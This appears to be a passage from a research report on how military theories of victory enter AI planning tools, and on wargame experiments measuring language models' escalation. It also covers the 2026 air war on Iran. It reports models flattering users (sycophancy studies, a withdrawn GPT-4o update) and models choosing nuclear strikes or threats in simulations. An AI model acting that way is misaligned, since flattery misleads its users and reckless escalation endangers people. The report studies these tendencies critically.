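The first TRACLM learned from the raw text and could not reliably follow instructions. For the third, a larger language model turned the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, which the researchers mixed with about 300,000 general ones. They told the larger model to add nothing to the source and never to mention it with phrases such as "based on the text". Omitting the source makes the answers cleaner, but it can also turn a manual's claims into statements of fact. If someone applied the same method to Air Force doctrine, "the Air Force expects leadership attack to work against rigid hierarchies" could easily become "leadership attack works against rigid hierarchies".

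TRACLM also accidentally learned a false claim. When asked certain questions about its origins, it confidently replied that OpenAI had created it, because some of the general question sets contained that statement. The error is trivial, but it is direct evidence that a model can repeat stray sentences from its fine-tuning data as fact.

The researchers built a set of tests called MilBench to measure what the models had learned. One test has 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at the US Military Academy and the Army's Command and General Staff College. Four others use military text to test language skills, such as filling in a missing word or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers added TruthfulQA to check general truthfulness.

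| Model | Fine-tuned on Army documents | Officers' course questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | Yes | 69.9% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 60.8% | 48.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | No | 62.6% | 48.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | No | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 72.9% | 36.4% |

TRACLM-v3, Mistral Instruct and Zephyr all started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so TRACLM's lead of seven to nine points over the other two on the course questions is probably due in part to its Army training. But two general models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, answered about 17 and two more questions correctly than TRACLM, respectively. These differences are too small to rank the three with confidence.

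The general models must have learned a good deal of doctrine from ordinary training text, which is some of the best evidence that a strategic theory could enter an AI system this way. Their scores may overstate how much doctrine they know, though, because some of the staff college questions came from study guides on the public internet, and the models might have seen those questions in training.

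These scores can't show whether doctrine is right, because the correct answers come from the manual. Suppose the test asked which enemies are most vulnerable to the loss of a leader. Under the Air Force's 2025 text, a model would be marked right for choosing "organizations with rigid hierarchies" and wrong for choosing "groups less than ten years old", although both Jordan's and Price's data suggest the second answer. If the test asked for the main mechanism of coercion from the air, the correct answer under the previous edition would have been denial. There would be no clear answer under the current edition, although nothing about coercion changed when the Air Force revised the text.

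A model's errors of recall are easy to catch by checking its answers against the manual, but this check won't reveal mistakes in the manual itself. Ruiz and Sell credit TRACLM-v3 with "perfect recall" when it lists the Army's eight principles of sustainment, but the model gave "awareness" where the Army's list has "integration".

The TruthfulQA column doesn't fill the gap, since the test covers popular misconceptions on subjects such as health and law. Llama 3 scored best on the officers' questions and worst on TruthfulQA, so models can rank differently on the two tests.

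### Manuals supplied with the question

A staff can skip the extra training and give the model a manual along with the question. Software often does this automatically by searching a document library and inserting the relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A theory clearly could enter this way, because the method is meant to make the model rely on the supplied text.

If an officer asks how air attacks coerce a government and the library holds the older Air Force publication, the model will probably answer that they do so mainly by denial. If it holds the 2025 edition, the model is more likely to list the erosion of a regime's support, unrest, and the threat of escalation. Neither answer shows what the model would have written without the manual.

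This is also the easiest route to inspect. A staff can read its own library, swap one edition of a manual for another and ask the same question again. It can also add research that contradicts the manual, such as Pape's campaign data or the surveys of bombed German towns.

### Planning templates and the center of gravity

The center of gravity, the source of an enemy's strength or will, is an idea of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. He never gave it a technical definition, and Western militaries have struggled to settle on a useful one, according to Military Strategy Magazine. They have kept the method anyway, and the 2021 edition of NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, added an annex on center-of-gravity analysis.

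The analysis works by breaking the enemy down. A planner names the center of gravity, lists what it can do, then what it needs in order to do it, and finally which of those needs are open to attack. For the seized island, two planners could fill in the same form like this:

| Step | Center of gravity: the garrison | Center of gravity: the president |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Hold the island against a landing | Order the garrison to stay |
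| What it needs | Food, fuel and ammunition by sea | Communications and loyal generals |
| What is open to attack | The supply ships | The bunker, or the generals' businesses |
| What the planner expects but need not write down | The government gives up an island it cannot hold | The next president orders a withdrawal |

The garrison column is a denial plan, and the president column is a plan to remove the leader. The template therefore doesn't contain either of the suspect theories, but the Air Force's examples of centers of gravity include both leaders and morale, so an officer who enters "the president" has followed doctrine. In Warden's five rings, that choice is already made, because leaders are in the middle. The template is still biased, because the officer has to enter a source of strength whose loss should be decisive, and there is no row for evidence that the loss would produce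 the political result.

Some officers want AI to help identify an enemy's center of gravity. In War on the Rocks' *Decline of Operational Art* (2025), Marco Lyons describes playing on the American side of a 2022 Defense Department wargame about a Chinese invasion of the Philippines in 2034. The American side lost badly, and Lyons blames planners who never connected their operations to the enemy's center of gravity. His remedies include AI tools that map an enemy's capabilities and vulnerabilities and identify its centers of gravity. He also expects AI assessments to be objective enough to reduce human bias. Still, the article's historical model is the 1991 Gulf War, with the Iraqi army as the center of gravity, which is the answer a theory of coercion by denial would give.

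*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software that follows the steps of military doctrine from mission analysis to the choice of a plan. The paper describes maneuver as positioning forces to strike the enemy's center of gravity by surprise. Its design shows that a doctrinal idea like this can enter through a system's structure, whatever the model inside has learned. However, the design is for battlefield operations, where an enemy unit may well have a center of gravity, and a proposal is not evidence of what the finished software would recommend.

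Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, make the fullest argument about this route in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They reply to Lyons that center-of-gravity analysis is only one tradition of military thought. German thinking relied more on a commander's judgment of where to concentrate forces as the battle developed, and Soviet thinking on sustained pressure against the enemy's whole system. They argue that AI amplifies whichever tradition already structures the planning. Network maps and predictive models suit a method that analyzes an enemy as a set of parts, while improvisation is harder to put into data. Planners who use such tools every day may gradually focus on what the software can represent and lose practice in everything else.

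The evidence comes from student teams in a classroom. Teams that followed the standard procedure quickly arrived at similar centers of gravity and courses of action. Several teams that spent longer on the problem, asking for example how the enemy's leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. This is useful evidence that a template steers people, although differences between the teams may also reflect ability or the teachers' prompting. The exercise did not test an AI system, so the claim about amplification is a plausible extrapolation from how people behave.

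A good reply to Sookermany and Slensvik is that a model learns about centers of gravity from text that also includes critics of bombing. A general model has probably learned something from discussions of Pape, surveys of the bombing of Germany and Japan, and arguments over killing terrorist leaders. It may give a better account of this literature than many of the officers who use the model could. It could also flag a weak plan that a staff trained only in the template would accept.

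Whether the model objects probably depends on what the staff asks for. If asked to discuss the plan, it can raise the critics' arguments, but a form with boxes for the center of gravity, its needs and its vulnerabilities has no room for them. The model can fill in that form correctly, as its users asked, without objecting. In that case the Norwegian argument still holds despite the reply, because the model's wide reading is of little use.

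### Raters, goals and agreeable answers

After a model has learned from text, companies usually refine it with human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the company trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters are officers who share a belief about bombing, plans that reflect it will tend to score higher. This can happen even if every rater is careful and honest, because they have little basis for judging a plan for a war that nobody has fought except how reasonable it sounds.

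One published design makes agreement with doctrine an explicit aim. Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, describe a planning model whose expert raters judge plans on quality and on adherence to doctrine. An earlier stage of training adds a penalty:

penalty = λ × ‖E_output − E_doctrine‖

Each E is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. One represents the model's output and the other represents key principles of doctrine. The double bars denote the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty increases as the output moves further from doctrine, whether the departure is a mistake or an improvement.

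A penalty like this would also preserve doctrine's cautions, including the Air Force's view that strategic attack alone is unlikely to be enough. It might not even enforce agreement with doctrine, because texts on the same subject often have similar embeddings even when they disagree. A plan that argues against leadership attack could still count as close to doctrine.

The goal engineers give a program can contain a theory of victory without mentioning doctrine. Suppose they tell it to find the set of strikes that disables the most targets on a list. The list reflects a theory of victory, which the program does not evaluate. The U.S. Air Force warns human planners against a similar habit, which it calls "target servicing", and admits that it is simpler than working back from the desired effect. It also concedes that staffs often have to judge the indirect effects of strategic attack subjectively.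 Software can count destroyed targets far more easily than it can measure a government's willingness to concede, so engineers will be tempted to optimize the count. Similarly, in a simulation with a casualty breakpoint, a program that searches for winning plans will favor those that push the enemy just past the breakpoint.

The remaining route starts with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to views the user had expressed. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, which suggests that human ratings encourage this tendency. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because it flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. The company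 partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A strategic theory can enter through the user's request, as when an officer asks for ways to break the enemy's will by striking the power grid. A model that drafts the plan isn't necessarily being too agreeable, since a human assistant given the same order would draft it too. But a good human assistant might add that such bombing has rarely won important concessions, so omitting that note would be a better sign of excessive agreeableness than drafting the plan.

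### Knowing, endorsing and applying

A model knows a theory if it can describe the theory accurately, endorses the theory if it affirms it when asked, and applies the theory if it builds a plan on it unprompted. In the case of the island, a tester could check for knowledge by asking what Douhet expected bombing to do, for endorsement by asking whether a blackout in the capital would make the neighbor withdraw, and for application by asking for three ways to get the island back. Only the last request shows whether the model proposes the blackout on its own and predicts that it will work.

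The officers' course questions measure knowledge, and TruthfulQA mostly measures endorsement. The 2023 medical study came closer to measuring application, because someone who asks how to estimate kidney function wants a method, not an opinion about race.

The routes probably differ in whether they affect which theories a model knows, endorses or applies. General training text gives a model knowledge of almost every well-known theory, including those it would reject if asked. Fine-tuning on manuals with the attributions removed could lead it to endorse a theory it previously only knew. Templates and goals could make a model apply a theory it doesn't endorse. For example, a model might answer correctly that killing a president rarely makes a state give up territory, but still enter "the president" as the center of gravity because the form requires an answer and doctrine lists leaders among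 the examples.

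## What experiments show about language models' strategic assumptions

A brief search found no study in which researchers directly asked language models whether bombing breaks a population's will or whether killing leaders makes a state collapse. Researchers have instead had models lead imaginary governments or advise real ones, and counted how often they chose force. Those counts measure willingness to use force, but the worry about planning tools is that they may assume force will produce a political result.

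A model may recommend bombing the power stations around the capital of a neighbor that seized an island because it predicts that the bombing will make the government withdraw, or because it was instructed to win and every other option it was given looks weaker. A second model may predict that the bombing would work but refuse to recommend it because civilians would suffer. Counting recommendations would identify the first model as the follower of Douhet, although only the second certainly predicts, as he did, that such bombing works.

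Several experiments also recorded the models' predictions and the reasons they gave for their choices. This evidence is more limited than the counts, but more relevant to this report's question.

### Simulated leaders who never concede

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024 that researchers still cite. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in wargames. Most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. Both studies tested models that are long out of date.

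Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games ran for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose their actions at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

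The models picked from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and the other 21 escalated from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. In about 650 choices, no model picked a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating option any model chose was the return to starting positions, which was picked 45 times. When the models de-escalated, they fought less hard without giving anything up.

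Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% also includes opponents who carried on as before. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model's threats. About 41% of the historical threats in Sechser's dataset succeeded, but Sechser counted eventual compliance rather than a milder move one turn later.

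Using nuclear weapons rarely made opponents back down. Payne gives two figures, 18% and 14%, for how often they de-escalated after a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target. The second figure comes from only 28 cases.

Payne's simulated leaders never gave in, unlike the governments that Douhet and Warden imagined, which give way once they are hurt badly enough. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that models predict every state will collapse under attack. But it doesn't show that the models reflect the research on coercion, because in Pape's cases governments usually gave in when their military position was hopeless.

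The difference matters if a planning system uses such a model to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy never conceded, bombing to break morale would look useless, which is roughly right, but so would cutting off the garrison's supplies, which is wrong on Pape's evidence. A casualty breakpoint makes a simulated enemy give up too predictably, while a model like Payne's could make it hold out when a real enemy would concede.

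How a model behaves as a target also doesn't reliably show how it expects other targets to behave. Some of the reasoning that Payne quotes from attacking models resembles an expectation of morale collapse. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead when GPT-5.2 failed to carry out a nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking", but GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won the game. In another game, Claude justified using a nuclear weapon as the moment "to break their resolve". So Claude sometimes expected its opponent to give in, although it never did so itself. Payne gives these passages as examples and doesn't count how often models reasoned this way.

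Payne gave every option a hidden score, with full-scale nuclear war at 1,000, and compared each model's forecast of its opponent's move with what the opponent did.

| Model | Average error in forecasts | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Almost none (opponents 6 points less aggressive than forecast) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Opponents 43 points more aggressive than forecast |
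| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Opponents 55 points less aggressive than forecast |

If all three models had assumed that opponents back down under pressure, all three should have underestimated their opponents' aggression, but only GPT-5.2 did. Its error is weak evidence of a theory about coercion, because the averages combine turns when the opponent had just been attacked with turns when it hadn't. GPT-5.2 may have expected restraint from everyone at all times. Payne has put the game records online, so someone could check whether forecasts of restraint became more common after an attack.

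### Rules that punish backing down

Payne's results may reflect the game more than the models. Each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return, because the rules did not allow a negotiated settlement in which both sides kept something.

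The scenario texts also discouraged conceding. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership, and in a third the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The instructions included the fear of surrender that Pape noted in real governments, so a model that took them literally would refuse to concede.

Even a model strongly inclined toward Douhet's or Warden's suspect theories would also have had little opportunity to act on them in the game. The game tracked territory and military strength, but it had no civilians whose morale might break and no way to kill the opposing leader.

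But the rules didn't force anyone to escalate, so they can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other over an alliance dispute under the same rules as the games that ended in nuclear strikes. The game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither copy went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One copy was slowly losing territory and still made no concession.

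Payne suggests two explanations for this. Training may teach models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The second would be a strategic theory with a long history in Cold War writing, which is certainly in the models' training data. The models' responses referred to credibility constantly. But several scenarios stated that backing down would destroy it, so the experiment can't show whether this belief came from training or from the prompt.

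Deadlines had an even stronger effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, mostly because it held back. When the scenario had a final turn, it won six games out of eight, and the average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seemed cautious in an open-ended test might recommend something drastic when a planning officer gives it a deadline.

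### How much the question changes the answer

Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the company that won the Thunderforge contract. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The model had five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, with the options in random order.

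Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. When there was no scoreboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58% of the time.

The answers varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could form opposite impressions of how aggressive it is.

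This instability weakens conclusions from experiments that ran each case once, including Payne's. A second tournament might well have had a different winner. But chance is unlikely to explain the absence of concessions, because even a rare option should have turned up a few times in about 650 choices.

The share of nuclear answers depended more on which country the model was advising than on the threats added to the prompt. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 points, and the increase was statistically clear for only three of the eight models. In a smaller check that let models propose their own answers, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Some of the variation between countries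 therefore probably reflects what the models know about each state's doctrine, which would be a small example of doctrine influencing recommendations through general training text.

The benchmark doesn't show what a model predicts a threat would achieve, because it ends when the model makes its choice and includes no question about how the other side will respond. The researchers also have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so they can't tell whether 8% or 23% is too high.

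Another experiment more cleanly separates willingness to use force from belief that it is effective, because the prompt tells the model that force will work. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with its rival, Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. According to the instructions, a launch eliminates Beta, wins the game at once and carries no risk of retaliation. The instructions don't mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

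When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning, Claude launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar drop in the winning case, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Language changed whether the models ordered the strike, but it can't have changed their estimate of whether the strike would work, since success was guaranteed. When Alpha was already winning, 80% of Claude Sonnet's Japanese answers mentioned things like moral concerns or the lives that would be lost, compared with 43% of its English answers. The launch also isn't coercion, because it destroys Beta without giving it a chance to comply. For both reasons, a 93% launch rate is not evidence that the model treats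 breaking an enemy's will as an effective strategy.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, and its record shows how little any one of them reveals about its general character.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear-armed state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
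| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state until a fixed final turn | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that can destroy its rival safely | 90 of 90 runs |

The last column mixes different units, and a long game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Even so, a procurement officer could argue that GPT-5.2 was restrained or that it was reckless, depending on which study they chose.

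### Making models less escalatory

The language a model is told to reason in can change how aggressive it is. In Touchent's experiment, with an English prompt and Alpha already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when given no instruction about reasoning, 93% when told to do all its reasoning in English, and 37% when told to do it in Japanese. Most of the difference between the two instructions therefore came from the English one, which looks harmless but more than doubled the launch rate. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, the rate was 7%.

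A headquarters would more naturally add an appeal to law. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) built a game around American pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing among eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance.

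Models escalated in 10.7% of their moves under a neutral prompt and 10.9% under a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. The rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented a coercive American takeover as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more under this prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 changed the most and Claude Opus 4.7 the least.

Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can largely cancel the effect of coercive language, but their design doesn't quite support this. They tested the legal prompt and the coercion prompt as separate conditions, along with a "mixed" one, so the 10.9% figure seems to describe games in which nobody had raised coercion. The legal prompt made no difference compared with the neutral one. The mixed games are the ones that would show whether a paragraph about international law restrains a model that has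 also been given a paragraph about taking territory.

The 28.6% figure is also flawed because it pools all six players. Denmark sending ships to defend Greenland counts as escalation, just as the United States threatening to seize it does. Part of the increase may therefore come from models predicting that coercion will meet resistance, not that it will work.

Some games in the project's archive are also not real, because their moves came from a stand-in program used for testing. By the paper's count, 317 of the 2,572 English games came from this program and another 70 are uncertain, together 15% of the sample behind the main results. If those games are spread evenly across the prompts, they can't account for the whole 18-point rise, because even a jump from no escalation to constant escalation in 15% of games would add only 15 points. The finding that a few models could acquire Greenland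 peacefully is more doubtful, because 49 of the 58 games in which this happened were in Danish or Chinese, and the paper doesn't classify any game in those languages as genuine.

Instructions of this kind affect which options a model will propose, which limits their value against inherited theories. A staff might add a paragraph on the law of war and find that its planning tool stops proposing strikes on power stations. If the commander asks for that option anyway, the tool will still have to predict what the strikes would achieve, and the added paragraph would not have corrected that prediction.

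### Newer models

By the end of 2026, staffs will mostly be using later models than the ones in these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4, which won the most games in Payne's tournament, dates from May 2025. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon and thought the new ones might behave differently.

There is some evidence that models' strategic tendencies persist across generations. Payne had studied older models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative even when this hurt them, and Anthropic's was flexible. Payne sees striking parallels in the nuclear games. However, GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint under a deadline, so the resemblance holds only in some conditions.

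Touchent's results point the other way. In English, with the two countries evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93%. These models come from one company and received the same prompt, so differences this large suggest that results for an older model are weak evidence about its successor. A newer model might be better informed about the history of coercion, or it might follow an officer's framing more faithfully.

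Jensen and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test systems as organizations have configured them. A model on a classified network, with its own standing instructions and a library of manuals, may answer differently from the public version these experiments used.

### Forecasts of a war in progress

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing what models believe. It asked five models to predict events in the first days of the 2026 war on Iran, which began after their training data ended. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small version of Gemini 3.1, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. At 11 moments between February 27, the day before the first strikes, and March 6, Li, Li and Zhou gave the models news articles published up to that point and asked what would happen next. They asked 42 questions whose answers they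 could later check, and five broader questions that they repeated each time.

Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. Their answers described the American military buildup mainly as a bargaining tool that would produce a deal, such as limited Iranian concessions in return for some sanctions relief. These predictions reflect at least a moderate belief in coercion by threat.

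After the killing of Ali Khamenei, the models mostly rejected the idea that removing a leader ends a war, arguing that an untested successor would have to look strong. GPT-5.4 wrote that new leaders in such states often consolidate their authority "by demonstrating resolve, not compromise". Claude wrote that the foreign attack had temporarily suppressed protest by stirring up nationalism, but expected unrest to become more likely as the war went on. Gemini noted that Iranian commanders had authority to fight independently, which would make a ceasefire order hard to enforce.

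The models' answers were also skeptical about air power. When Li and colleagues asked whether the United States might send ground troops, several models answered that aims such as regime change would be hard to achieve from the air. From March 1 onward, nearly all the models described a clean regime change through bombing as very unlikely. These answers are much closer to Rajan and Jordan's views than to Warden's.

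The earliest forecasts are an exception. Across the day before the strikes and the first day of fighting, Gemini predicted a "power transition" within one to three months, and the two Chinese models expected a political transition within two to six weeks. The researchers used these phrases to summarize many answers. A transition could mean the fall of the Islamic Republic or only the appointment of another supreme leader, so it is hard to tell whether the models expected a collapse.

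The researchers scored the checkable forecasts by how close each probability was to what happened. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, an average error of 28 percentage points. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.5. The models did best on energy supplies and markets, at 0.79, and worse on leadership and political signals, at 0.67. Their forecasts were therefore less reliable on the kind of question a theory of victory has to answer.

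The wording of some questions also made it hard to learn much from the answers. One question was whether the conflict could lead to a rebel army forming inside Iran, and another was whether the change of leader could set off protests. Both outcomes are close to what Douhet and Warden expected, but almost anything "could" happen in a war, so a model can answer yes without expecting either one.

Li and colleagues asked each question only once, so they can't show how much the answers would vary between runs. It helps somewhat that their model setting makes output more repeatable than the setting used in the nuclear benchmark. A more serious problem is that some later news seems to have slipped into the supposedly earlier articles. When asked whether Iran was likely to retaliate as of February 28, Claude replied that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases. It also mentioned the appointment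 of Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader, which Li and colleagues date to March 3.

A further difficulty is that the articles contained opinions as well as events. Claude argued that Iran had lost its fear of total war and quoted an analysis from Responsible Statecraft, a magazine generally skeptical of American military intervention, in support. Some of the doubts the models expressed about killing leaders may also have come from the commentators they had just read. A military headquarters would supply its own intelligence reports, doctrine and commander's guidance instead of Reuters and Al Jazeera articles, and the same models might then make quite different forecasts.

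## The 2026 war on Iran: where the theory of victory came from

The war those models were meant to forecast is the biggest test so far of leadership removal against a state. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States launched air campaigns, Roaring Lion and Epic Fury, against Iran. In *La fureur tombée du ciel*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Noël and Tenenbaum (2026) count about 18,700 sorties and 23,800 targets in the 40 days before a ceasefire on April 8. The allies did not invade, and no armed movement inside Iran fought on their side. They did have other advantages, since Israel had already damaged Iran's air defenses and missile forces in 2024 and 2025, and its spies had penetrated the Iranian security services.

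### The strike on the leadership and the expected uprising

In the opening hours, 30 air-launched missiles hit a single compound and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defense minister, and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime. Israel attacked three meetings at once, and 40 senior officials died in about 40 seconds. Noël and Tenenbaum know of no earlier leadership strike on this scale.

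According to Middle East Eye, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that killing the leaders and then running covert operations could lead to a mass revolt. Hours after the first strikes, Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" once the bombing was finished. The Israeli air force then attacked the forces that would have to suppress a revolt, bombing the headquarters of the Guards and of the Basij, a militia that polices the streets. From mid-March its drones targeted Basij checkpoints in Tehran, using locations that Iranians sent to the Israeli army's Persian-language accounts. Estimated deaths among the Guards, the police and the Basij exceeded 11,000.

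No mass uprising came, and no senior Guards commanders are known to have defected. On March 19 Netanyahu acknowledged that a revolution needs a ground component, and the same day Trump ruled out a major ground operation.

Iranians may have had several reasons not to revolt. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that a century of strategic bombing has reliably produced solidarity instead of rebellion. This goes somewhat further than the German evidence, which showed apathy more than solidarity. In Iran, fear may explain as much as solidarity does, because the security forces had crushed large protests in January, killing 3,000 people by the government's count and tens of thousands by other counts. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, also kept asking Iranians to stay at home until he made a "final call" to rise up.

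The government's survival is easier to explain because it had prepared for this kind of attack. In 2005 Khamenei set up a center to plan how the regime could survive a popular revolution or an American strike on its leaders. From 2008 the Guards split into 31 provincial corps, each with its own intelligence, supplies and Basij battalions, and with orders issued in advance. Sensitive posts had successors planned three to seven levels deep. Iranians call this arrangement "mosaic defense".

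From March 1, Iranian drones struck ports in Oman, which had not attacked Iran. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Tehran had not chosen these targets and that military units were acting on earlier general instructions. The strikes continued after his statement. Decentralized command, which protects a state from paralysis, can therefore also make it harder for a new leader to order a halt. This is a problem for an attacker who kills the old leader in the hope that the successor will order one.

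The allies also disagreed about what they wanted from a successor. Noël and Tenenbaum argue that the United States hoped for more accommodating leaders, from inside the regime or outside it, and for some regional stability, while Israel wanted a complete break whatever the consequences. Before Iran had chosen a successor, Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, announced that whoever it chose would be a target, which gave the next leader little reason to concede. Just Security similarly argues that the first strike used up the campaign's greatest leverage before any bargaining and showed the government that its survival was at stake.

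### What the bombing achieved

Noël and Tenenbaum judge the campaign against five declared objectives and a sixth that the allies added when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil.

| Objective | Situation at the April 8 ceasefire | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regime change | Khamenei's son in power, no mass uprising | Failure |
| End the nuclear program | Surface sites largely destroyed, but about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium still in Iran | Partial success |
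| Destroy missile forces | About 70% of launchers out of action by the US count, but Iran still firing | Partial success |
| Destroy the navy | 155 vessels destroyed by the White House's count | Substantial success |
| Cut off allied armed groups | Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias still active | Failure |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Almost no traffic, with oil at $104 a barrel against $70 before the war | Not achieved |

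The clearest success was an aim that explosives alone could achieve, while the two clearest failures were aims that depended on people changing their behavior. Destruction can do little to guarantee such a change. Destroying Iran's navy was supposed to keep the strait open, but Iran kept it closed with mines, coastal missiles, drones and small boats.

The campaign still arguably succeeded in part. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, the English summary of the study, credits the allies with "an unprecedented mastery of airpower" across several lines of operation. Iran's daily ballistic missile fire fell by 86% after the opening salvos, partly because the allies were destroying launchers and partly because Iran was running down its stocks. By late March, experts thought Iran probably could not make more short- or medium-range missiles until it rebuilt its factories. The allies had 39 aircraft destroyed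 or damaged, including in accidents, very few for so many sorties. An Israeli planner who wanted a weaker Iran for the next few years, whoever governed it, could fairly say the bombing achieved that.

Political effects may also take longer to appear. Noël and Tenenbaum call their verdict suspended and point out that Milosevic lost power about 18 months after the Kosovo war, although they think his fall had largely domestic causes. Their caution is fair for a study that stops at the ceasefire. But the plan was for the regime to fall during or soon after the bombing, so if it fell in 2028 after an economic crisis, that would be weak evidence for the theory the allies acted on in February.

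The ceasefire looks at first like successful coercion. In late March Trump threatened to destroy power plants, oil wells and desalination plants unless Iran reopened the strait within 48 hours, then repeatedly extended the deadline. On April 7 he warned that a whole civilization might die that night. The next day Iran accepted a ceasefire and agreed in principle to reopen the strait gradually. Most of the sites he had threatened were still standing. Pape would call this a risk strategy, since the pressure came from the threat of future damage.

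However, the concession was small. The strait had been open before the war, so Iran was offering to undo its own countermeasure, and the allies had by then stopped demanding a new government. Within about a day, Iran partly closed the strait again in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon. The threats may have led to a pause, but they achieved none of the original objectives.

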